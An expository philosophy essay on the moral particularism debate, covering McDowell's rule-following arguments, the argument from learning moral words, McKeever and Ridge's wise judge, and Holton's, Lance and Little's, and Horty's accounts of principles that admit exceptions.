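Even if reasons change with context, the changes might follow a short rule, or the shortest rule might be almost as long as a list of the cases. McDowell has two arguments against expecting much from such a rule. One is about someone trying to learn a moral word from outside the community that uses it, and the other is about what it takes to follow any rule, even in arithmetic. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that nobody could learn moral words unless there were a pattern to pick up.

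### Learning a word from outside

Suppose Ines moves to a village where people often call things crass. She doesn't understand what bothers them, so she keeps a list of examples: a man asked at a funeral what the coffin had cost, a woman described her pay rise to a neighbour who had just lost his job, and somebody took a loud phone call on a hospital ward. Ines guesses that the word covers talking about money and making noise in solemn places. Then a widow jokes about the price of the coffin at her husband's funeral, and nobody finds it crass, but they all find it crass when a guest quietly congratulates her on being single again.

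Crassness, like cruelty, is a thick concept. Non-cognitivists hold, roughly, that moral judgements express attitudes and don't report moral facts. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom explains that they claim one can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept, and that a person can master the concept without evaluating anything because the descriptive part has a shape of its own. If so, Ines could learn which acts the villagers call crass and treat their disapproval as a further fact about them.

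McDowell argued against this in a 1981 paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He thought an outsider who didn't try to see why the villagers disapprove might be unable to group together exactly the things they call crass. However long her list grew, she wouldn't be able to use it to classify the next case. Simon Blackburn called this idea "shapelessness". A moral concept is shapeless if the things it covers have nothing in common that anyone can state in non-moral terms.

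Ines doesn't have to start minding crassness herself. An atheist can get quite good at predicting what believers will call blasphemous by working out what matters to them, and McDowell can say that the atheist has then understood the concept through its evaluative point. This is a plausible account of how people come to grasp such concepts, but it doesn't show that crass acts share nothing one could describe in other terms. Ines may have been looking for the wrong kind of feature.

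The argument also assumes that disapproval is part of the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate, Väyrynen thinks that words like "lewd" may only suggest disapproval. If mostly people who dislike sexual explicitness say "lewd", hearers will infer the dislike from the choice of word, even if the word's meaning is purely descriptive. The concept would then not be evaluative, but that wouldn't help Ines much, since a descriptive meaning can be as hard to define as any other.

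### Adding two

McDowell's other argument, in "Virtue and Reason", is against the idea that if virtue is knowledge, the knowledge could be written down. On that view, a kind person knows some general truths about how to behave, sees that one of them applies, and deduces what to do. McDowell thinks this is implausible for any reasonably adult moral outlook. If someone turned their views about honesty into rules, however subtle, they would sooner or later meet a case in which applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong. They needn't have changed their mind, because the rules might never have captured their views.

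A generalist may suspect that Tom is then being inconsistent. Rational people treat like cases alike, and it can seem that only a rule could settle which cases are alike. McDowell calls this belief in the need for a rule a prejudice and attacks it with an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil can't see that he has done anything different. When a person understands "add 2", we tend to imagine something like clockwork in her mind that will produce the right numbers unless she gets distracted. Nothing she has done or said can show that it is there, because her behaviour so far is always finite, and so are her explanations of it. If someone had stopped the odd pupil at 500 and asked what he was doing, he too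 would have said that he was adding 2. Assuming that a person has the clockwork therefore gives us no extra reason to expect her to write 1002 after 1000.

McDowell doesn't think we should worry about this. We are confident that other people will write 1002, and he wants to change our view of what supports that confidence. Looking inward doesn't help, since the pupil who deviates could have sworn in advance that he would never go astray. McDowell also imagines a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 but feels that habit has taken over and that he is no longer going on in the same way. We are equally confident that this won't happen to us, and the supposed mental mechanism doesn't explain that confidence either.

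McDowell bases his own account on the work of the American philosopher Stanley Cavell. According to Cavell, people learn words in some situations and then use them in others, mostly in the same way, because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is similar to what. He calls what they share the "whirl of organism". McDowell admits that people can feel a kind of vertigo when they think that nothing firmer keeps their use of words consistent. He thinks they comfort themselves by picturing rules as rails that extend to infinity.

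Suppose Tom and a friend disagree about whether it would be cruel to give Maya his verdict in a letter, and both have run out of arguments. McDowell thinks there can still be a right answer, even if Tom couldn't state a formula for cruelty that would settle the question. Someone who believes in the rails will say that unless Tom could in principle state one, there is nothing to be right about and the two of them are just deciding how to use a word. McDowell replies that even in arithmetic, a deduction persuades us only because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. This dependence is easier to see in ethics, but he thinks it is no more of a threat there.

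This removes one reason for believing in moral principles, but it isn't evidence that there are none. Anyone can write down the rule for adding 2, which is that the nth number is 2n. McDowell accepts that a person can explain a step in the series by deducing it from the rule. He denies only that the rule could work without our shared responses. A generalist can accept this about moral principles too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that, on this approach, particularism might be true wherever people apply concepts or reason at all. If the categorical imperative had the same status as modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", Kantians would have little reason to object.

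McDowell's direct claim, that no code could capture a mature moral outlook, does bear on principles. But as Sukristiono (2025) points out in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, McDowell means a code of exhaustive principles from which one could deduce what a virtuous person would do. Sukristiono, though a critic of generalism, finds this definition too narrow because it leaves out generalizations like Ross's prima facie duties. Ross could agree with McDowell that nobody can deduce an overall verdict from a code, since he said much the same himself.

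### The argument from learning moral words

Jackson, Pettit and Smith set out their argument in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). It goes roughly like this:

1. Moral truths supervene on non-moral ones.
2. People learn moral words from a finite number of examples.
3. They go on to apply these words correctly to new cases.
4. They can do this only if the cases have something in common that they have picked up from the examples.
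5. Given supervenience, there is therefore a pattern in the non-moral facts.
6. A principle could state this pattern.

Particularists can grant the first premise. Supervenience guarantees that some universal claims are true, but those claims don't amount to an account of morality, as Leibowitz (2009) also argues in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*. The argument therefore depends on its premises about learning.

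McDowell agrees that moral teaching is sparse, since a parent shows a child what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why. But he thinks the sparseness counts against generalists. If the child had to extract a universal formula from so few examples, with nobody stating it, she would have to make a "leap of divination". He finds it less mysterious that, among creatures with a common nature and a shared way of life, this sort of teaching makes a child more sensitive to certain similarities.

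Number series help to show what is at issue. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2n. They also fit

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

because the added product is zero for each of the first four numbers. The first formula gives 10 as the fifth number, and the second gives 10 + 24, or 34. Endlessly many other formulas fit the same four numbers. So having something in common is easy, and a learner gets nowhere unless she already finds some ways of going on more natural than others. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, since they claim only that she latches on to something. But it does mean that what she latches on to may depend on what human beings are like as well as on the examples.

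The premise that the cases must have something in common can also be questioned. A child might compare each new case with the old ones it most resembles, so that the cases overlap like members of a family without all sharing any one feature. A generalist could turn this into a principle too, by saying that an act is cruel if it is closer to the remembered cases of cruelty than to the other remembered cases, but he would then have to say how to measure closeness. Particularists will doubt that he can do this without relying on moral judgement, because they think that which similarities matter depends on the rest of the case.

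Another possibility is that crass acts share only a moral feature, their crassness, and that the village children learn to recognize it. A generalist will answer that nobody detects crassness directly. A child has to pick it up from who said what to whom, in what tone and on what occasion. Her brain is finite and sorts scenes by these ordinary features, so some finite description must fit the way she sorts them.

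This seems to me a good reply as far as the child is concerned. McDowell can accept it, because he allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why people don't suddenly go on in strange ways. He objects to a mental mechanism that consists in grasping a formula. But a description of how the child's brain sorts cases would describe her, mistakes included, rather than what makes acts crass. To turn it into an account of crassness, the generalist needs her to be right about nearly all the cases, including ones that would baffle her.

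### What kind of pattern would matter

Gardeners learn the word "weed" from examples and apply it confidently to new plants. Someone who knew botany but didn't know what gardens are for would find the word baffling, because weeds share no distinctive ancestry, shape or chemistry, and a poppy may be a weed in a wheat field but not in a flower bed. The pattern is easy to state in terms of what people want rather than botanical features, since a weed is a plant growing where people don't want it.

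So people who have a concept may at first be the only ones who can see its pattern, and may later state it in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes this weak form of shapelessness from a stronger one. On the weak form, we cannot learn from an evaluative word's meaning what non-moral features its instances share. This rules out principles that are true by definition and use only non-moral terms, but people who knew which things the word covers might still discover what unites them. On the strong form, nothing non-moral unites them. The entry adds that thinking about the meaning of moral words cannot settle whether the strong form is true. Ines's difficulties support only the weak form, which is no threat to most generalists.

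Moral concepts might instead follow a pattern that is too long for anyone to survey. If twenty yes-or-no features can affect whether an act is cruel, and the shortest accurate rule is a list of every combination, reading it out at one combination a second would take about twelve days. With thirty features it would take 34 years, and with forty nearly 35,000. Nobody could use such a rule to decide what to do, but generalists could still accept it as a standard. Many utilitarians already think people shouldn't consult the true standard of rightness, and a very long rule could still explain each verdict if every entry picked out the features that mattered.

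The way children learn is evidence against the most extreme version of this possibility. With twenty features, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways of sorting the combinations into cruel and not cruel. A child who has heard verdicts on a thousand cases can't have narrowed these down to one unless she started out strongly inclined towards some of them. If children end up mostly right, cruelty must be fairly regular by the standards of human learners. But a pattern can be regular enough to learn and still be much too long to state. People can learn to recognize a friend's face, for example, but find it hard to describe the face well enough for a stranger to recognize it.

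The last possibility is that moral concepts do follow a pattern, perhaps even a short one, but that the pattern explains nothing. Leibowitz mentions that in 1894 an astronomer proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.00000016 to fit the observed motion of Mercury. The new exponent might have matched every observation of Mercury without explaining why the planet moved as it did, which Einstein's general theory of relativity explained in 1915.

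Leibowitz raises a similar objection to a strategy that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong recommends to generalists. Whenever a particularist finds a counterexample to a principle, the generalist can either reject the verdict or add an exception to the principle, until no more are needed. Leibowitz replies that the resulting principle might have no counterexamples left but would be obviously ad hoc. This is a fair complaint about a bare list of exceptions, but it doesn't apply if the exceptions share a rationale. For example, promises extracted by force and promises extracted by fraud both fail to bind because the promiser had no real choice.

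A pattern that explains nothing can't be a standard, but it could still be an excellent guide. So a particularist who rejects both kinds of principle has to show both that the pattern doesn't explain moral verdicts and that people can't usefully follow it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith have an easier task if they only want to show that a pattern exists, but that wouldn't show that it is a principle in either sense.

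They do want more than this. Schroeder classes them as constitutive generalists, who think that the basic moral principles are conceptual truths and that a person has to accept them to be competent in moral thought. If knowing what "right" means is a matter of grasping the pattern, then the principle that states the pattern is part of the word's meaning. This would answer the objection that the pattern is a coincidence, but it raises a serious problem, because it implies that anyone who understands the word already knows, at least implicitly, what makes acts right. Yet nobody has produced a widely accepted definition of "right" in non-moral terms, and someone who already doubts that there are moral principles will see no reason to expect one. McKeever and Ridge, who are generalists themselves, reject this view.

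### What a wise person would have to know

McKeever and Ridge base their argument for moral principles on moral knowledge rather than on the meanings of moral words. Suppose Tom knows that he ought to tell Maya the truth. He has noticed only a limited number of facts that bear on the question, so he could in principle list them. Any act for which all these facts hold must also be right, provided that nothing in the situation stops them from being reasons and there are no other reasons. McKeever and Ridge conclude that moral knowledge always brings at least one principle with it, though the principle includes unspecified conditions.

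Leibowitz doubts that this is a principle, because it seems to amount to little more than supervenience. Schroeder objects to McKeever and Ridge's claim that Tom couldn't be justified in reaching a verdict on limited information unless some hedged principle were true. He argues that someone who has seen a hundred swans, all of them white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white. It is far from clear that this depends on a true principle that, other things being equal, a hundred white swans mean that every swan is white. Schroeder supposes that they would want to treat the two cases differently, but he can't tell how.

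To get to principles without hedges, they turn from Tom to a person of practical wisdom, who can tell what is right across a very wide range of situations. Their example is Wanda, who visits an entirely alien culture. They think that if Wanda is wise and has all the non-moral facts, she should be able to work out which of the culture's practices are wrong, even though her old habits won't help her much there. They argue that the best explanation of her success is that she already knows every kind of consideration that can be a reason, everything that can defeat, enable, strengthen or weaken one, and how they all interact. Since a human mind is limited, there can't be too many of these, and one could combine them into a finite set of exceptionless principles.

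*Explaining Moral Knowledge* (Leibowitz 2014) describes the steps Wanda would have to take. She goes through a mental list of possible reasons and notes which are present. She then checks a list of things that could disable or enable them, and another of things that could increase or decrease their weight. Finally, she finds the principle for how reasons with these weights balance out, and deduces a verdict from it.

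It is unclear why anyone should grant that people like Wanda are possible. McKeever and Ridge say that particularists must, because they aren't moral sceptics. Schroeder replies that a person can reject scepticism by accepting that people know some moral truths, without believing that anyone could judge correctly in any completely new circumstances. He thinks McKeever and Ridge do better when they appeal to fiction, since readers seem able to judge what characters do in societies quite unlike their own. But novelists write for readers like us and usually show us what we need to notice.

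Leibowitz compares wisdom with the skill of an off-road motorcyclist. If she learned to ride in one kind of terrain, we expect her to cope with slightly different terrain and to learn faster than a beginner on very strange ground. We don't expect her to ride perfectly everywhere immediately. He describes Wendy, who is as reliable as Wanda in familiar and fairly familiar places but can't form any moral judgement in a radically alien one. Most of us would probably still call Wendy wise. If so, a theory of wisdom needn't explain Wanda's ability to judge in radically alien places.

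He also questions whether Wanda would need only the facts. Even if a computer could tell her the position and properties of every particle in the alien world, it seems absurd to expect her to work out from this what anyone there ought to do. McKeever and Ridge could reasonably reply that they meant facts in a form people can understand. But someone then has to choose which of the countless true descriptions to give her, and choosing one that brings out what matters already requires some of the skill they wanted to explain.

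Schroeder's strongest objection draws on reasons for belief. You might learn that milk has gone off by smelling it, or from the date on the carton, your flatmate's expression or the news that the power was out all night. But you might have a cold, the date might be a misprint, or your flatmate might be joking. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be evidence for anything and that almost anything can defeat it. Yet people still know when milk has gone off, and if that knowledge doesn't require a short list of possible reasons and defeaters, it is hard to see why moral knowledge should.

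McKeever and Ridge could answer that some people are wise about morality in general, but nobody is wise about evidence in general. But a good detective or doctor comes fairly close to being wise about evidence in general, and the alien culture was supposed to be the evidence that some people have general moral wisdom.

Leibowitz adds that the checklist account makes moral knowledge all or nothing. Ordinary people don't have the complete lists, so they can't get moral knowledge the way Wanda does. If they get it some other way, perhaps Wanda does too and is just better at it. If they can't get it at all, a child who has just hit her brother doesn't know that it was wrong. McKeever told Leibowitz that he allows for other routes to moral knowledge, such as taking someone's word for it, but particularists won't agree that most people know right from wrong only at second hand. We also know that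 many things are dangerous without having a complete list of what can make an act dangerous. Wanda would also have to know when to consult her lists, which raises the same problem as the case of John on the subway, who never realized that there was anything to judge.

It is unclear whether McKeever and Ridge meant the checklist to describe how people actually think. They offer no experiments, and they say elsewhere that their view is compatible with theories on which people classify things by comparing them with a typical example or with remembered ones. Leibowitz considers the charitable reading that the checklist is only a rational reconstruction of what Wanda does. He objects that an explanation has to be true, so a process that Wanda doesn't go through can't explain her success. Treating the checklist as unconscious doesn't help either, because McKeever and Ridge say that the wise person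 "can articulate" the items on it.

They could drop this last claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the case to logic, where we might credit someone with a grasp of modus ponens to explain why she reasons well, without supposing that she ever uses it as a premise. Leibowitz goes too far in thinking that any account weaker than the full checklist is compatible with particularism. Exceptionless principles that Wanda couldn't put into words would still be principles, so if she relied on them, generalists would be right about her. But her success alone gives us little reason to think that she does, once we have admitted that people acquire other kinds of knowledge without such principles.

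### Dancy's "contentless ability"

In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy describes the good judge as someone who "gets it right case by case" because she is sensitive to a broad range of features and doesn't mistake their relevance, and he says there is nothing more to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls this a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. In *Ethics Without Principles*, he says that moral knowledge is more like knowing how to do something than like knowing that something is true.

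Dancy presumably uses "contentless" to mean that no body of general truths makes up the good judge's ability, so we couldn't pass it on by writing those truths down. He doesn't mean that she knows nothing. Many abilities are like this. A person can ride a bicycle without knowing any mechanics, and a physicist who knows a great deal of mechanics may be unable to ride one.

The comparison with cycling leaves out much of what good judges do. They reason, draw comparisons, change their minds when someone points out a detail, and explain themselves to people who disagree. A cyclist doesn't need to do any of this to stay upright. Saying that good judges have an ability to judge well also doesn't explain why some people have more of this ability than others, why a person may judge well about friends and badly about money, or how thinking about one case can help with the next.

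Leibowitz thinks particularists can do better by explaining one piece of knowledge at a time. If we ask how John knows that Jim is upset, a perfectly good answer is that John noticed how restless Jim was, or that he knows Jim has had bad news. Jim's being upset may depend on the state of his brain, but John doesn't need to know anything about that. Similarly, we can explain how Jane knows that an act is right by saying that she knows it was compassionate, that she has been in such a situation before, or that a reliable friend told her. None of these answers includes an exceptionless principle. Leibowitz admits that they don't explain how moral knowledge is possible, which he regards as a separate and much harder question. A generalist will also want to know why an act's being compassionate is evidence that it is right, if compassion doesn't always count in favour of an act.

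McDowell says slightly more than Dancy about where the ability comes from. He thinks examples and a little discussion can sharpen a person's sense of which situations are alike. Dancy looked for a model in neural networks, which can learn to sort examples without being given a rule. In both cases the ability is learned, and it would be surprising if the learning produced nothing we could call content.

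Dancy's comparison of an experienced judge to a mechanic suggests the same conclusion. Unlike Wanda's lists, the mechanic's checklist never has to be complete, and he uses it only to decide where to look. But he knew before this car came in that worn brake pads can cause a squeal.

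## Moral generalizations that allow exceptions

A defeasible generalization is a general claim that remains true and explanatory despite having exceptions. For example, "worn brake pads squeal" is true and helps explain why a car is squealing, even though some worn pads are quiet. "Lying is wrong" may be a claim of the same kind. If some moral claims are like this, a person can believe in moral principles without thinking that anyone could list everything that affects whether they apply in a given case.

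Suppose Maya is hiding in Tom's flat from a man who means to kill her. The man knocks and asks where she is, and Tom says she has gone to Leeds. On another evening, Tom and Maya are playing Cheat, a card game in which players lay cards face down, say what the cards are, and seldom win without lying. Tom puts down a four and a nine and says "two queens". Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer at the door, but few philosophers now agree with him. Nobody objects to Tom's bluff in the card game.

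Ross could say that there is still a reason not to tell the lie at the door, but that saving Maya's life outweighs it. The lie would then be an exception only to the claim that every lie is wrong overall. There seems to be no reason against the bluff, so it looks like an exception even to Ross's more modest claim that lying always counts against an act.

### Holton's extra clause

In his half of the symposium with Cullity, Richard Holton starts from the fact that adding premises to a deductively valid argument can't make it invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity. "Lying is wrong, and this is a lie, so this is wrong" looks valid, but adding the premise that the lie will save Maya's life seems to make it invalid. Particularists claim that for any principle and any set of facts, we can imagine a further fact that would reverse the verdict, and then another that would reverse it back.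 Holton calls this the supersession argument. If it works, it seems that no valid argument could lead from true principles and non-moral facts to a moral verdict.

Holton replies that merely possible facts shouldn't worry us. If Tom lies to Maya about her novel, it doesn't matter that the lie would have been fine had she been dying, because she isn't. What the argument needs is a premise to the effect that nothing else is relevant, and a matching clause in the principle:

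1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong.
3. That's it.
4. So this is wrong.

"That's it" means that no other true moral principle, together with the facts, supersedes the principles in this argument. An argument supersedes another if it relies on a more specific description of the act and reaches an incompatible verdict. At the door, Tom can argue from the premises that this lie will stop a murder, and that if something is a lie that will stop a murder, and that's it, then it is permissible. The simpler argument against lying is still valid, but its third premise is false. The principle against lying is still true, because it never applied to lies about which there is something more to say.

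Holton can treat the bluff the same way, as long as there is a true principle that permits lies in games where bluffing is the point. He has to assume there is one, though few people have thought they needed a moral principle about card games.

Holton's view is principled particularism, on which every true verdict is supported by some true principle, but no finite set of principles supports them all. He compares this to arithmetic to show that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. But each truth follows from some set of axioms, since one could add that truth as an axiom. Nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn, and Holton thinks this should make people hesitate to say the same of ethics without a code. The comparison helps less with learning than with arbitrariness, because short rules cover most of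 the arithmetic that children learn.

On this view, principles can justify a verdict but are little use for finding one. Tom can't discover whether his lie is wrong by deriving the answer from the true principles, because he can't be sure which principles to start with.

### Privileged conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under privileged, or normal, conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate, they recognize more ways than Holton does for conditions to fall short. Another moral consideration may take precedence, as at the door, or the generalization may lose its point, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. They therefore don't need a competing principle about games, which makes their treatment of the bluff more natural than Holton's.

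"Normal" can't just mean "usual". Most frogspawn dies before it becomes a frog, but a biologist can still truly say that frogspawn develops into frogs, and can explain the failures by what interfered, such as a fish or a dry spring. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that claims about normality don't imply any definite frequency, because how often normal conditions occur depends on how the world happens to be. Lying could be normally wrong even in a town where most lies were told to murderers.

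For Lance and Little, moral skill consists partly in knowing how the present case differs from the normal one. A person who understands lying sees that the card game Cheat departs from ordinary talk, in which people rely on each other's word, and knows how far it departs. If Maya looks up from her cards and asks whether the last train is still running, Tom can't answer with another bluff. No rule of Cheat covers the question, but he can tell that they have stopped playing for a moment.

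But something has to make certain conditions the privileged ones. For lying, a plausible answer is that bluffing in Cheat makes sense only to people who already know what it is to tell someone something sincerely, while sincere talk doesn't depend on games like Cheat. It is harder to find such an answer for killing. Someone who says that peace is the privileged condition and war is a departure from it may only be repeating that killing is normally wrong.

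### The basis of a principle

Väyrynen looks for a deeper explanation of why increasing inequality can make a policy bad. Perhaps inequality is bad when, and because, it is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. If so, it isn't bad when the people who have less are worse off through their own choice, or when it makes everyone better off than they would otherwise be. The same basis explains both why inequality is bad in some cases and why it isn't in others. A hedged principle refers to this basis instead of listing the exceptions.

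Suppose lying is wrong because it exploits trust that the hearer is entitled to place in the speaker. During the game, Maya doesn't trust what Tom says about his cards, so he has no trust to exploit. The man at the door does trust Tom, or at least may act on what he hears, but he isn't entitled to an honest answer that would help him commit murder. The same account of why lying is wrong therefore explains both exceptions, since neither lie exploits trust that the hearer is entitled to.

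This is a better explanation than a list would be, but it relies on the word "entitled". A particularist will ask how Tom knows what people are entitled to if he doesn't judge case by case. A generalist may instead object that if lies are wrong because they exploit trust that the hearer is entitled to place in the speaker, we could drop "lying is wrong" and keep the principle about trust, which may have no exceptions. Crisp made a similar move when he replaced lying with dishonesty. A defender of hedged principles can answer that people often know that a feature matters for some underlying reason long before they can state it, as doctors knew that willow bark relieved pain before anyone had isolated the chemical responsible.

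### Tigers, mosquitoes and lies

"Tigers are striped" is a generic, a sentence that generalizes about a kind without words like "all" or "most". A tiger born without stripes doesn't make it false. Thakral argues in *Moral principles as generics* that moral principles involve the same sort of generalization.

Generics differ greatly in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes have wings" is true of nearly all mosquitoes, while "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though few of them do. According to the encyclopedia entry, Thakral applies this range to moral principles. "Pleasure is good" might have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong", and the principle against torturing babies just for fun might have none, like "in chess, bishops move diagonally".

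On this account, both of Tom's lies can be exceptions without any special clause. But it doesn't help us tell them apart, since the generic doesn't explain why one lie has a consideration against it that saving a life outweighs and the other doesn't. Thakral accepts that principles aren't suited to determining whether a particular act is wrong, but thinks they may still be fundamental to how people acquire moral knowledge.

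Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, describe ethicists who want to accept both a judgement about a case and a principle that implies the judgement is false, and so have to give up one of them. If the principle is a generic, there may be no conflict, since "lying is wrong" doesn't imply that Tom's lie to the murderer is wrong. That result is welcome in Tom's case, but a man who fiddles his expenses could just as easily keep his belief that stealing is wrong by treating his own claims as exceptions.

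A generic probably can't explain anything. A particular tiger has stripes because of its genes, not because tigers are striped. In *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws*, Luke Robinson argues that generalizations, even special kinds, can't by themselves explain what moral principles are supposed to explain or necessarily connect a reason to an obligation. If he is right, "lying is wrong" could be true without helping to make any lie wrong. His argument is also a problem for Lance and Little, who want their generalizations to be explanatory. Väyrynen can say more in reply, because the basis he mentions is the kind of thing that could make an act wrong.

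### Two defaults and a drug

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), John Horty makes exceptions precise by building a theory of reasons on default logic. This logic allows a person to draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it later. A default is a rule for moving from a premise to a conclusion unless something blocks the inference.

We need two defaults to represent Dancy's example of a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. L means that a thing looks red, D that you have taken the drug, R that the thing is red, and B that it is blue. The symbol ∧ means "and".

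- δ₁: L → R (looks red, so is red)
- δ₂: L ∧ D → B (looks red after the drug, so is blue)
- δ₁ < δ₂ (the default about the drug takes priority)

We also assume that nothing is both red and blue all over. The facts trigger a default when they include its premise. A triggered default is overridden if the facts also trigger a higher-priority default with a conflicting conclusion.

Without the drug, the only fact is L. It triggers δ₁ but not δ₂, so you conclude R, that the thing is red.

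With the drug, the facts are L and D, which trigger both defaults. R and B can't both be true, and δ₂ has priority, so you set δ₁ aside and conclude B, that the thing is blue.

Adding a fact has made you withdraw a conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary deductive logic. Holton solved the same problem by adding a premise. Horty keeps the premises unchanged and uses a nonmonotonic logic, which allows such withdrawals.

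According to a review of Horty's later book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, he takes reasons to be the premises of the defaults you use. Without the drug, you use δ₁, so the fact that the thing looks red is a reason to believe it is red. With the drug, you don't use δ₁, and looking red is instead part of your reason to believe the thing is blue. The two defaults and their ranking are the same in both situations. Horty can therefore reconcile variable reasons with principles, because what counts as a reason for what changes with the facts while the general rules that determine it stay fixed.

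Ranking defaults does not account for every exception. Suppose a different drug makes everything look red. Once you have taken it, how a thing looks is no evidence of its colour, so there is no rival conclusion to take priority. You need a further default for disregarding δ₁, which leaves you with no conclusion about the colour. Horty's theory includes such defaults, and epistemologists call their effect undercutting.

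The same distinction fits Tom's two lies. Suppose one default leads from "this would be a lie" to "don't say it", and another from "this would save a life" to "say it". At the door, the facts trigger both, and the default about saving a life has priority. During the game, a further default sets aside the one against lying. Tom may then bluff but has no duty to, which seems right. None of the other accounts separates the two lies as clearly.

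Sometimes neither default has priority. If Tom has promised to be at Maya's reading and at his brother's wedding at the same hour, one consistent set of conclusions supports keeping the first promise and another supports keeping the second. According to the review, Horty develops two ways of getting from reasons to what one ought to do. On the credulous approach, Tom ought to do whatever at least one set supports, so he ought to go to each event, though he can't go to both. On the sceptical approach, he ought to do only what every set supports, which might just be to go to one or the other. Horty also lets default reasoning set the priorities among defaults. For instance, Tom might think that, by default, an older promise takes priority over a newer one, and then learn that his brother had asked first but released him from the promise.

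Like McKeever and Ridge's formulas, Horty's theory defeats the argument that variable reasons rule out principles. It improves on the formulas because someone reasoning by default can reach a sensible conclusion from a few defaults and add more as she meets new drugs, whereas Wanda needed complete lists to judge correctly. But a sensible conclusion can be false. If you don't know that you have taken the drug, you will reasonably conclude that a blue thing is red. So incomplete defaults can be good guides, but a set of defaults could serve as a standard only if it gave the right verdict when all the facts were known. A particularist can still expect that no finite set would do so.

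Horty's logic can represent different conceptions of a principle. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks builds one model in which principles contain "unless" clauses, and another in which they state only what counts for or against an act, not what to do. A third model combines the two. So someone can accept Horty's logic without deciding whether "promises ought to be kept" is more like one of Ross's prima facie duties or a rule with built-in exceptions.

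### "Wrong unless it isn't"

A hedged moral principle is useful only if the hedge has content of its own. If "lying is wrong, other things being equal" means only that lying is wrong except when it isn't, it is true but useless, since it would be equally true that lying is right except when it isn't. Väyrynen grants that some hedges make a principle trivial in this way, but points out that biology and psychology seem to have genuine laws that permit exceptions.

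Holton's clause has some content. When Tom claims that there is nothing more to say about a lie, he risks having someone point out a relevant fact he has missed. Utilitarians need such a clause too. A utilitarian who has listed the pleasures and pains that an act will cause can't conclude anything until she adds that the list is complete.

Holton credits a subtler threat of triviality to Timothy Williamson. Take the absurd principle that if something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it. A counterexample would be a killing that you shouldn't do and of which "that's it" is true. But someone can describe any ordinary murder as a killing in a world where grass is green, and put forward the principle that if something is a killing, and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it. An argument from this principle uses a more specific description and reaches the opposite verdict,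 so by Holton's definition it supersedes the argument from the absurd principle. That makes "that's it" false in the absurd argument, so the murder is no counterexample. The same trick works for any case, so the absurd principle comes out true, and so does every other moral principle.

Holton's solution is that a moral principle mustn't contain unnecessary clauses, so the one about grass isn't a moral principle. He admits the details are unclear. The restriction is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing which facts are morally irrelevant, and holists think a fact's relevance can change from case to case.

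Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that Holton's "that's it" clause is viciously circular. The clause means that nothing supersedes the argument, but Holton defines superseding for principles that themselves contain the clause. Holton noticed the circle and thinks it harmless, because one can learn the two notions together. He seems right as long as only finitely many facts bear on an actual case, since one could then start with the principle that mentions all of them and work back to the simpler ones. If infinitely many facts were relevant, there would be no such principle to start from.

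Applying a principle to a new case is a better test of whether it is empty than a definition of emptiness. Suppose Tom is planning a surprise party and tells Maya he is busy on her birthday. Under Holton's principle, the lie is wrong unless something supersedes it, so Tom still doesn't know whether it is wrong. To apply the principle about exploiting trust, he can consider whether he is exploiting Maya's. She trusts him, but she will be delighted to learn what he was hiding, so it is doubtful that he is exploiting her. If she hates surprises and has told him so, the answer changes. This principle isn't empty, because it could turn out to be mistaken.

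Exceptions can even be evidence for a rule. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses the legal maxim that one can infer a rule from the exceptions people make to it. A sign saying that parking is free on Sundays gives drivers good reason to think they must pay on Mondays. Similarly, a family that agrees to allow lying during the card game Cheat shows that it doesn't allow lying at dinner. This inference works only because people can recognize the exception's limits.

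### Which accounts are particularist

Holton is a particularist in that he thinks principles could never be complete. But he also thinks they are true and justify verdicts, which would make him a generalist on many definitions.

Väyrynen counts Dancy, Lance and Little as the most prominent particularists. Lance and Little reject exceptionless principles, but they think that generalizations with exceptions explain particular cases. In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy treated a claim like "pain is bad" as closer to a useful reminder that pain has often been bad and may be again. On explanation, Lance and Little are therefore nearer to Väyrynen, a generalist, than to Dancy. Väyrynen also argues that default reasons don't favour particularism, since generalists can believe in them too.

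Thakral is harder to classify. He is close to particularism about standards, because he denies that principles determine whether particular acts are wrong, but close to generalism about how people come to know right from wrong. Kuusela's proposal in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, which defends Dancy's approach against Rebecca Stangl, is more plainly particularist. Kuusela holds that people can derive a principle from a single case, actual or imaginary, and that the principle then creates a general presumption about other cases. For example, once we have seen what Tom's flattery would do to Maya, we may presume that flattering another novelist is wrong unless we find a reason why it isn't.

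### The judgement that remains

A particularist may claim that all of these accounts support particularism. Depending on the account, Tom has to judge that nothing supersedes his argument, that conditions are normal, that the murderer isn't entitled to the truth, or that one default has priority over another. If he can do that, it may seem that he could have judged the lie directly.

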